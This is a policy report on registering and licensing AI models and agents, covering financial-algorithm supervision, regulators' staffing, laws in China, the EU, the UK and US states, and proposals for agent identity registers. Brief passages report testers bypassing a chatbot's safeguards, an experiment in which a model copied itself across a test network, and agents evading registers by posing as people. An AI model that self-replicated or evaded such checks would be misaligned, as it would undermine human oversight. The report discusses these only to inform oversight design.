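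Some firms had not clearly documented what counted as a material change. Without a written definition, an inspector cannot easily tell whether a firm has skipped a required test. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms had a limited understanding of how the suppliers had developed them, and relied on the suppliers' simulations for testing. Most businesses that deploy AI agents will be in this position, because they will rent the model.

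The FCA says these findings apply to "some", "many" or "most" firms, and in a sample of ten, "some" could mean two or six. It does not explain how it chose the firms or what share of the industry they represent. The firms also wrote most of the documents, so the favourable finding on pre-trade controls rests largely on their own evidence.

The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. In two cases it also asked for an attestation, a formal statement that the firm is meeting a requirement or will do so, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). By September 2025, it had made no further data requests as part of its continuing work on these controls, but that was only weeks after publication, too soon to tell much about the long-term follow-up.

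The FCA's previous review of this kind appeared in February 2018, seven and a half years earlier. The FCA supervises trading firms in other ways between reviews, but an algorithm that changed every week would have gone through about 390 versions in that time.

### The bodies that would supervise AI

The three government bodies with the most relevant expertise in AI concentrate on models and do not approve individual agents. All three have small staffs compared with the 260 reviewers in the example.

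The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Commission told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together have 71 people, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027.

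The EU AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Like the FCA's data request, these letters take little work to send, but the office needs staff who can understand the replies.

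The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its first two years of testing covered more than 30 advanced models. If 100 people had spent those two years only on testing, each model would have received an average of fewer than seven person-years of work. The true figure must be lower, because the staff also do research.

Some tests are much quicker. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But finding one weakness is easier than establishing that a model has no serious ones. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that cheaper tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative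 evaluations may be expensive".

*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute also has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The institute can therefore spend its time on the models it considers most important. A supervisor that had to review every filing could not choose in this way.

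The US equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026 it had about $15 million for the year, while the UK institute had almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the US centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies take part voluntarily. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated in September 2026, lists six teams, none of them hiring. In November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

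The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the government had asked of it. It put the full cost of each technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the 260 reviewers in the example would cost $91 million a year, more than the estimate for the whole centre, and would cover only 100 firms.

The institute also explains that this work is hard to speed up because evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to find out what the model can do at its best. They may then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. A two-hour review of a changed agent would leave little time for either task.

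Prior approval might still be feasible for the most powerful models, since a few companies release a few dozen of them a year. The UK institute already tests about 15 a year. But thousands of businesses may deploy agents, and each can change its agents' instructions at any time.

### Does a licence save work or move it?

In the example, the supervisor needs 20 officials to license firms however often the agents change, but the firms then have to employ people to check the changes. With weekly updates, each firm makes 2,080 changes a year. At two hours each, the checks would take 4,160 hours, enough work for 2.6 people per firm, or 260 people across 100 firms.

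Licensing still saves the supervisor some work. A careful firm would check its own changes under either model, and registration with approval adds a check by the supervisor. Licensing replaces most of the supervisor's checks with a yearly inspection. The supervisor then has to trust the firms more, although their reviewers have an interest in approving their employer's work. Staff may also skip internal checks. At Citigroup, traders changed a limit about 985 times in 14 months without the approval that the firm's own procedures required.

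An inspector could not make up for this by repeating the firm's work. At two hours per change, 320 hours would be enough to recheck only 160 of the 2,080 changes, or about one in 13. The inspector would do better to examine the firm's process for releasing changes, which applies to all 40 agents, and then test a small sample. For example, the inspector might ask who can raise the refund agent's payment limit, then look for cases in which somebody raised it without permission.

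This work needs nearly the same expertise as reviewing the agents. An inspector with no technical background could confirm that a firm had written policies and held approval meetings, but that would repeat the mistake of Knight's compliance staff. To notice a missing control, an inspector has to know how agents fail. The FCA found that compliance staff at trading firms could not properly challenge the algorithms when they lacked technical knowledge.

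Under licensing, a supervisor therefore needs fewer experts, but they must be just as skilled. This is still a considerable advantage, because such people are scarce. The New York Times reports that the UK institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and that many of its staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. A government that could not recruit 260 experts on those terms might be able to recruit 20.

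Another option is to license the auditors. A draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, would put the US centre in charge of licensing and overseeing independent organisations that audit models. According to Transformer, developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. If ten auditing companies covered the 100 firms in the example, the supervisor would have ten organisations to inspect. But the auditors would need to hire experts too, and Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the AI Office's staff.

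## Do current AI laws register systems or developers?

Current AI laws do some of each. China, the European Union and the United Kingdom list AI systems. California, New York and Illinois impose duties on the companies that build the most powerful models, but don't decide whether they may operate. None of these laws licenses individual developers the way FINRA registers the people behind trading algorithms. Three bills in the US Congress would add stronger controls, and one would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

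These laws would treat the online shop's refund agent very differently. In China, the shop would probably have to file it before customers could use it. The agent would not be in the EU's database, because the EU's AI Act does not list handling complaints and refunds as a high-risk use. The UK's register covers only tools that public bodies use. The American state laws would apply to the AI company that built the agent's model, if that company is large enough, but not to the shop.

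### China: filing before launch

China's scheme makes registration a condition of market entry for private companies. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes two tracks, both run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. On the first, a company files an algorithm that serves the public, and officials focus on its effects on users. On the second, a company files a large generative model, and officials focus on its training data, its safety measures and what it could do.

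The rules apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". They define neither phrase, but in practice they cover every AI service open to the public, including chatbots and image generators, even if a foreign company developed it. A refund agent that chats with customers would therefore probably count, although it has little to do with public opinion.

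A company files an algorithm online, in three parts:

- The company supplies its business licence and identity documents for its legal representative. It also names a person responsible for the algorithm and proves that it employs that person.
- It assesses the algorithm's security on an official template. There are seven templates, including one for recommendation algorithms and two for generative AI.
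- It describes the product, including how users reach the algorithm, how many use it each month and how the product protects young people.

To file a large model, the company must also hand over its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and the questions it uses to test the model. The CAC's local office then tests the model and consults the company repeatedly, although Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this stage. The benchmark is a 2025 national standard that requires audits of training data, monitoring of the model's output and risk management after launch.

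Both tracks amount to prior approval, since a company may not launch without a filing number. A company that does may have to withdraw the service and pay a fine, and in extreme cases the responsible individuals face criminal liability. Some app stores help enforce the rule by refusing new apps that lack a number. After launch, the company must report any change to the filed information within ten working days. This is quicker for the company than India's rule for retail trading algorithms, under which a changed black-box algorithm needs a new registration before use.

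By November 2025, China's algorithm register held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, and 76% of those organisations had only one. About 67% of the entries were generative AI services for the public, and another 20% were generative AI that one company supplies to others. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had the most entries, with 33. If each agent needed its own entry, the example firm in the previous section would need 40, more than Tencent has. An entry therefore probably covers something broader than one agent.

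Local governments pay companies to register algorithms, which complicates the count of registered systems. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each one. These subsidies bring small companies onto the register, but they also give companies a reason to describe one system as several.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the approval works. The CAC publishes only a short description of each algorithm, in batches of Word documents that nobody can search as a whole. Pi and colleagues doubt whether officials can fully verify the detailed submissions, and they did not measure whether the scheme prevents harm. They still used the public entries to map the growth of generative AI in China and the companies behind it. DeepSeek, for example, first appeared on the list in June 2024, seven months before its best-known model drew worldwide attention.

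### The EU's database has yet to fill

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems in a database that the European Commission runs. The duty covers a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. An agent that screens job applications would normally need an entry, even if it used the same model as the refund agent.

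To register a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, the provider gives its name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short account of how it works, and a declaration that the system complies with the Act. Public authorities must also register when they use a high-risk system. Most of the database will be open to the public, but entries on policing and border control go into a restricted section.

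No official approves entries in the EU AI Act's database. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the required assessment itself, and must do a new assessment after any change the Act defines as a substantial modification. Registration is therefore a disclosure requirement, although a provider that fails to register can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Until December 2027, a company with a recruitment agent has no duty to register it, and nobody can tell whether providers will fill in the entries accurately.

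The EU AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Their providers must notify the European Commission, which can also place a model in this category on its own initiative. The notice covers the model, so a business that builds an agent on it does not normally have to file one.

### The UK's open register

The UK's register has been running for longer, but it covers only the public sector. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools. The standard began as a voluntary scheme in 2021 and became mandatory for central government departments and some other public bodies in February 2024. It applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people.

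Each organisation fills in the same template for every tool and publishes the whole record on a searchable website. A senior official is responsible for its accuracy. Nobody outside the organisation reviews the record before it is published, and an organisation that publishes nothing can still use its tool. Pi and colleagues attribute this partly to the scheme's scope, since the government is mostly regulating itself.

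The register held fewer than ten records in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025. Making it mandatory clearly helped, but it is hard to judge how complete the register is because nobody knows how many tools it should include.

Register entries can go out of date. For example, in 2022, police in Hampshire and Thames Valley registered a tool for judging the risk of further domestic abuse. In the record, they listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 they had neither added the assessment nor updated the plans, and Pi and colleagues learned only from other sources that the project was on hold. In 2022, a House of Lords committee had recommended regular reviews of the register and some form of penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

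The organisation also decides which changes are substantive enough to need an update. A firm under RTS 6 makes a similar judgement about its trading algorithms, but it must keep records that a regulator can inspect. The UK's register relies on journalists, campaigners and the public to check its records, and they can't complain that a record omits a change until they find out about it.

### California, New York and Illinois: duties on large developers

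Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier AI (the most powerful general-purpose models), according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a Washington think tank. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed that December and later amended, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

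*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four main duties that the laws share. A developer must adopt a safety framework, publish it (often with sensitive parts removed), assess its models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures against the risks it finds. The laws apply only above high thresholds for the computing power used in training and the developer's size, so they are close to entity-based regulation.

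California's SB 53 does not require developers to register themselves or their systems, or to get a license. According to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025), covered developers must publish their safety documents and report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties if they do not. The lack of a register probably matters little for now, because only a handful of companies train models at the scale the law covers, and California could identify them without one. It would matter much more if the same approach applied to the thousands of businesses that deploy agents.

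New York comes closer to a register. As amended, the RAISE Act appears to require large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners with a new office in the state's financial regulator. This is disclosure rather than licensing, because developers do not have to prove that they are competent or safe before they start work.

The Illinois law goes furthest in checking developers' claims about themselves, because it requires an outside party to evaluate their models. Legislators in California and New York removed the same requirement before their bills became law, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. California's governor had already vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS concludes that states have passed modest bills, which require roughly what the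 leading companies already do, while stricter ones have failed. If so, these laws may do little to change how careful companies behave, and their main effect may be to stop companies from abandoning their own rules.

### The FRONTIER Act would register companies

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

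The FRONTIER Act contains the clearest example of firm registration. It began as a bipartisan bill, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it entered the House on 23 July. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it without a formal Republican partner. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies into three tiers:

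| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified model, and a report of each critical safety incident within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | One with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | The duties above, plus registration, a published safety framework and a yearly audit |
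| Very large frontier developer | One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | The duties above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A large developer could not build, release or run a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement would give the developer's names, addresses, contacts and main owners. A private company would have to list everyone who held a stake of 5% or more, or had held one in the previous five years. The developer would renew the statement every year, and the regulator would publish a list of developers that had filed.

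The registration clause gives the regulator no power to reject a complete and truthful statement, although the ban on operating without one resembles a licence. The statement leaves out the developer's models, which the developer would describe on its own website. The government would therefore have a list of companies and owners, but anyone who wanted a list of models would have to compile it from those websites.

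The penalty for failing to file would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year. Breaches of the other transparency duties could cost up to $1 million a day. The filing penalty would do little to deter a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI but had no product to sell would fall below the revenue threshold and would not have to register, unless an affiliated company's revenue raised it above the threshold. It would still have to report on its models and incidents.

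The bill's actual licensing requirement applies to the verifiers, the independent organisations that would assess the largest developers at least every six months. They would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, even to developers that pay their fees.

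According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could still suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it.

### MONITOR would approve models, and SAFE would do some of both

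Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, because a company would need approval before releasing one. In this report's terms, that is system registration with prior approval. Like the FRONTIER Act, MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

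The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

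MONITOR and SAFE could therefore both keep a model off the market, but a slow regulator would affect them differently. Under an approval rule, a company must wait for a decision, so an understaffed regulator would hold up safe models. Under a power to block, the company can go ahead unless the regulator acts in time, and dangerous models might get through if it is understaffed.

SAFE would also control companies directly. The federal AI testing centre could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in its work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit applies to how a company does its research, so regulators could not enforce it with a list of released models. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Commerce Secretary's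 power to order a halt would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

The three bills would regulate agents mainly through the models inside them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. If a shop connected its refund agent to the wrong bank account, the loss would fall outside the federal regulator's responsibility. The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, but states could still have regulated businesses that deploy AI.

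An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the override could cover all three state frontier laws.

### Is Washington already holding models back?

The US may already have an informal version of model approval. In August 2026 the think tank Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation, that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The blueprint's executive summary gives no examples.

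In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it could find software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House then considered mandatory review of models before release. A June executive order set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. On 12 June, however, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

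The government has therefore restricted at least two models, and informed observers think it now expects a say before release. The word "regularly" is harder to support, since the documented case was a single directive limiting who could use the models. ARI's complaint about unspecified criteria is stronger, because a developer refused a licence under a statute could at least see which test it had failed and challenge the decision in court.

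Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### The regimes compared

Several of these regimes require a named individual, but none requires a test of that person's competence, and no professional body can bar them from working on AI. China requires a named person for each algorithm, the UK a senior official for each record, and the FRONTIER Act three contacts for each large company. Being named may make these people more careful, as it may for developers registered with FINRA.

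| Regime | What it lists or controls | Who files | What entry takes | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm filing | Each algorithm open to the public | The company offering the service | Self-assessment and official approval | Blocked launch, removal, fines, and criminal liability in extreme cases |
| China, large-model filing | Each large generative model open to the public | The company offering the model | Further documents, testing and official approval | The same |
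| EU database, from December 2027 | High-risk systems and their providers | The provider, and public authorities that use a system | Disclosure, without approval of the entry | Fines |
| UK register | Algorithmic tools in government | The public body using the tool | Disclosure, without outside review | No penalty |
| California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers, with no list in California | The developer | Published safety framework, incident reports and, in Illinois, outside evaluation | Civil penalties |
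| FRONTIER Act, July text | Large frontier developers | The developer | Yearly statement and fee | $10,000 a day for not registering |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | The developer | Approval before release | No lawful release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier models, and developers' conduct | The developer, with government evaluators on site | Federal standards and government testing | Blocked release, and liability for harm to third parties |

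## What would a register of AI models and agents achieve?

A register of AI agents would help people harmed by an agent find out whom to sue. A register of the most powerful models would show a government which ones exist and what their makers know about them. Either could also give a supervisor a quick way to stop a dangerous system, as long as customers check the register. Neither would show that a system is safe. Hadfield argues for both, with a confidential register of models and a public register of agents.

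### A confidential file on each frontier model

Governments know little more about frontier models than the developers choose to publish. A road-safety regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but outsiders can do little comparable testing of a frontier model, because companies keep their methods secret, university researchers cannot afford to train one, and there is no established science for predicting what a model will do from how it was built.

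Hadfield first proposed a national register in 2023, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Before offering one of its most advanced models in the country, a developer would have to disclose:

- how much computing power and data it used in training, and how many parameters (the values that training adjusts) the model has
- the nature and sources of the data
- the tests it had run
- what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks

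The model would not have to meet any standard. Officials would keep the file confidential and could penalise a developer for omissions or fraud. The 2023 proposal set the threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model of the time. The threshold was meant to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, not the point at which models became dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act would list companies but leave them to publish information about their models on their own websites, so this register would supply the missing list of models. Staff who read every developer's file could also build expertise that the government lacks. But the proposal requires no particular tests, so a company that had done little testing would have little to disclose.

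Customers would do much of the enforcement. Hadfield would penalise commercial buyers that used an unregistered model, much as employers can face penalties for failing to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. A foreign developer would then have to register or lose those customers. The buyer's software might check the register each time it used the model, so suspending the model's registration would stop the buyer from using it. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that its rivals had not tested for, the registry could suspend the rivals' models while they investigated.

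An off-switch for a model would also stop every harmless product built on it. If the model behind the online shop's refund agent lost its registration, that agent would stop working until the shop found another model, as would agents at every other business that relied on the suspended model. A fault at the registry could have the same effect if every use required a live check. Software could instead rely on a check from the past hour, but a suspended model might keep running for up to an hour.

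### A name and address for each agent

Companies must register a name and an address for legal papers, so anyone with a claim against a company knows where to send them. An AI agent can make a contract without either. People who used OpenAI's Operator in mid-2025 had to enter their own names and card details for each purchase, so the seller knew who was buying. But AI companies want agents to work for days without supervision. Hadfield calls it "glib" to answer that the user is responsible, because the seller may be unable to identify the user.

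Lawyers disagree about whether users or developers should pay for the harm that agents do. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) points out that every side assumes somebody already knows which agent caused the harm.

Hadfield would require highly autonomous agents to have a public, durable identity linked to an accountable person or company. The law would also require businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it. A supervisor could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law, which would immediately remove most of the agent's commercial value. Agents may eventually own property and face lawsuits in their own names, as companies do. They would then also need assets or insurance to pay claims.

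### Other designs for an agent register

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of the idea, in which agents would attach identifiers to some of their actions, such as a request to a bank's computer. An identifier could lead to a particular agent or show only that some agent was involved. It could also come with an "agent card" listing the agent's tools, permissions and test results. Separate activity logs would record the agent's inputs and actions, so that investigators could trace a harmful action to the instruction behind it. The paper left open whether the law should require any of these measures.

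Chan and colleagues warned that if people delegate most of their affairs to agents, information about the agents could amount to information about their users. Chan, Wei and colleagues followed this up in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a wider study of the shared systems that agents would need.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, borrows from company law and offers three tiers of registration:

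| Tier | What the deployer does | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Obtains a unique identifier for the agent | The legal system can recognise the agent |
| Standard | Also records its function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy | Legal protection for the deployer, including limited liability |
| Full | Also posts a bond and adopts a contract that both people and software can read | Money for claims and a procedure for disputes |

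Limited liability gives deployers a reason to register, and Werbach expects the records to help insurers price the risk, so the scheme could sustain itself without a government mandate. But a limit on what the deployer owes leaves the victim to bear any loss above it. If an agent with a £10,000 bond caused a £50,000 loss, the victim could be £40,000 short unless a court set the limit aside, which the scheme allows in cases of abuse.

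In November 2026 *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed linking each agent's entry to legal documents that define its authority, such as a contract or a spending mandate. Software would check each significant action against those documents before the agent took it, and block the action or refer it to a person if it exceeded the agent's authority. This would catch some mistakes before they did damage, whereas the bond in Werbach's scheme pays out afterwards. But somebody would have to write the limits correctly, and the design still needs testing in practice.

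*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes registering a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by people and run by AI systems. Its public entry could state, for example, that a particular agent may commit the company to no more than $10,000. A seller's computer would check a digital certificate against the register in perhaps a fifth of a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu reported in August 2026 that Argentina's Congress was considering a law of this kind and that Delaware had introduced a similar proposal.

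They also described a more private alternative, which participants had designed at a workshop that month. An agent would register through a third party and receive an identifier that worked like a number plate. A shop could see that somebody was responsible for the agent, but to find out who, it would have to ask the registry and might need a court's help. Shops could choose whether to check for an identifier. The scheme could start without new legislation, but it lacks the compulsory checks that Hadfield's off-switch depends on.

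Arbel and colleagues explain why voluntary checks would leave gaps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with the AI. Buyers and sellers of illegal goods both prefer anonymity, and some honest businesses would rather not check if doing so might lose them a sale. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them.

### What working identity schemes verify

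By late 2026 private companies were running identity schemes for agents, particularly for payments. Visa and Mastercard launched theirs in October 2025. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Mastercard's chief digital officer as saying that shops need to know whether the agent is legitimate or a malicious bot, whether the customer authorised the purchase, and whether the agent followed the customer's instructions.

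Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent digitally signs its message, and the shop can verify the signature. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, the company vets the businesses that provide the agents and replaces the customer's card number with a token that only the authorised agent can use. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* adds that the check links the agent to an authenticated customer and to the limits of its authority.

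These checks cover whether an agent is legitimate and authorised. To find out whether it followed its instructions, someone has to compare them with what it bought. Mastercard and Google launched Verifiable Intent in March 2026 to record the customer's identity, the instructions and the outcome, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026). On 10 September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International announced a framework for making their separate schemes work together, Forkast reported.

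Software companies also sell identity systems that businesses use internally. One from Palo Alto Networks keeps an inventory of a firm's agents, gives each a credential for a single task and cancels it when the task ends. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that such systems establish technical permission but not legal responsibility. An agent with permission to contact a supplier's website may still place a larger order there than its owner allowed.

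Governments have done less. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a US bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would have the federal standards agency identify technical standards for authenticating agents.

### One purchase, from identity check to court

Suppose a marketing firm lets its AI agent spend up to £2,000, but the agent orders £20,000 of computing time from a cloud company on a 30-day invoice. The firm refuses to pay.

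| Stage | No register | Register of identities | Register that also records authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The cloud company sees an account name and an email address | It confirms that the agent has a valid entry | It also sees the £2,000 limit |
| Order | It accepts | It accepts | It refuses, or asks the firm to approve |
| Unpaid invoice | It asks the email provider and the AI company who is behind the agent, and may need a court order | It looks up the firm and its address for legal papers | No £20,000 debt arises |
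| Lawsuit | It cannot properly begin until it has a name | It sues, and the court decides whether the firm must honour an order above the limit | There is probably nothing to sue over |

A register of identities would save the cloud company from having to search for the firm, but the company would still have to prove in court that there was a contract. A judgment would be worth little if the firm had no money and had posted no bond. With the workshop's more private identifiers, the company would also have to request the firm's name before suing.

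If the agent had paid by card through one of the existing schemes, the cloud company would already have had its money and the card network would have known whose card it was, so a public register would add much less to that sale. It would matter more to someone outside the sale, such as a hospital whose website the agent attacked with the computing time it had rented. The hospital would have no contract with the marketing firm and would not belong to the card scheme. Hadfield argues that private schemes can manage relations only among their members and the parties to a transaction. With a public register, the hospital could trace the attack to the cloud company's computers, ask which registered agent had rented them, and look up the firm.

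### What a single entry would cover

An entry for each product would not identify a defendant, because thousands of businesses may use the same product. An entry for each version would go out of date with every update. An entry for each running copy would identify exactly what acted, but there could be far too many entries. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, an agent asked to speed up a home internet connection starts seventeen copies of itself and works with agents from other companies. Some of those agents no longer exist when the FBI arrives three months later. If the marketing firm's agent started seventeen copies for every job and did ten jobs a day, it would add 62,050 entries a year.

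*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that would record each copy of an agent as a "child" of the agent that made it, under the same responsible person, and could cap the number of copies and their total spending. Arbel and colleagues would register the A-corp instead of counting copies, since anything that presents the A-corp's certificate acts for the same owners. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can trace an agent's family tree whether the agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

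To sue, a victim needs only a link from the action to a person, so one entry per deployed agent should be enough. An off-switch needs a more detailed register, because revoking one copy's credential would leave the other sixteen running, while revoking the whole A-corp's certificate would stop all its unrelated work. The proposed child entries would fall in between, because cancelling an agent's authority would also cancel that of every copy beneath it.

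### Borrowed identities and agents that pose as people

A digital signature proves that the signer holds a secret key, which could be stolen. Arbel and colleagues would treat any action with an A-corp's certificate as the A-corp's own, so if the certificate were stolen, the owners could lose the company's assets. This gives them a strong reason to guard the key, but it is harsh on a small business whose key is stolen despite reasonable care. Visa's tokens and credentials that expire after one task reduce what a thief can do. They help less if an attacker tricks the genuine agent into misusing its own credentials.

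An unregistered agent could also avoid the check by claiming to be a person. Arbel and colleagues promise that people buying for themselves would face no new identity checks, so an agent could still do this under their proposal. Preventing it would mean asking customers to prove that they are human, which Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge would be a burden. They would require more identification for riskier activities, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or making biological materials. People already have to identify themselves to open a bank account, so an agent posing as a person would need a false identity to open one.

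A register of AI agents would still leave a gap outside financial exchanges. Algorithm IDs work on an exchange because every order has to pass through it, but an agent can send emails or post messages through thousands of services that never check for IDs.

### Downloaded models and foreign agents

Suspending a registration would block a model only where a seller or a piece of software checks the register, so someone who had already downloaded the model could keep running it at home. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should need a registered model for purely internal use. She considered open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, too small to meet the 2023 threshold, but that judgement dates from 2025.

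OpenClaw shows how quickly software without a central operator can spread. It is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read email and execute commands. Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that it took off among developers in late January 2026 and that more than 260,000 people had bookmarked it on the software site GitHub by March. Because no company operates all these copies, each user would have to register. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for large unregistered deployments, but that would miss agents on home computers.

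Some agents might not have a willing user. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an Anthropic experiment in which, in four of five trials, an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers in a test network. The researchers had made the break-in step trivial, so the result shows that a model can spread once it has access, but it doesn't show that a model can defeat good security.

Proponents reply that unregistered agents would struggle to get money and computing power if banks and cloud companies refused to serve them. Each business that joined would make evasion harder. But *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that a register cannot stop an agent from breaking into a device and using its processor. Unregistered agents could also use cryptocurrency, which has no built-in identity checks. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies could train agents to refuse it unless a person explicitly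 tells them otherwise, but someone who downloaded a model could undo this by retraining it.

Foreign agents are easier to reach if they need local customers. The duty on buyers would apply to the cloud company wherever the agent's owner lived. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's registered agents if they meet minimum standards, as they already recognise foreign companies. A victim might still win a judgment that the owner's home courts would not enforce, so a local representative or a bond would be useful.

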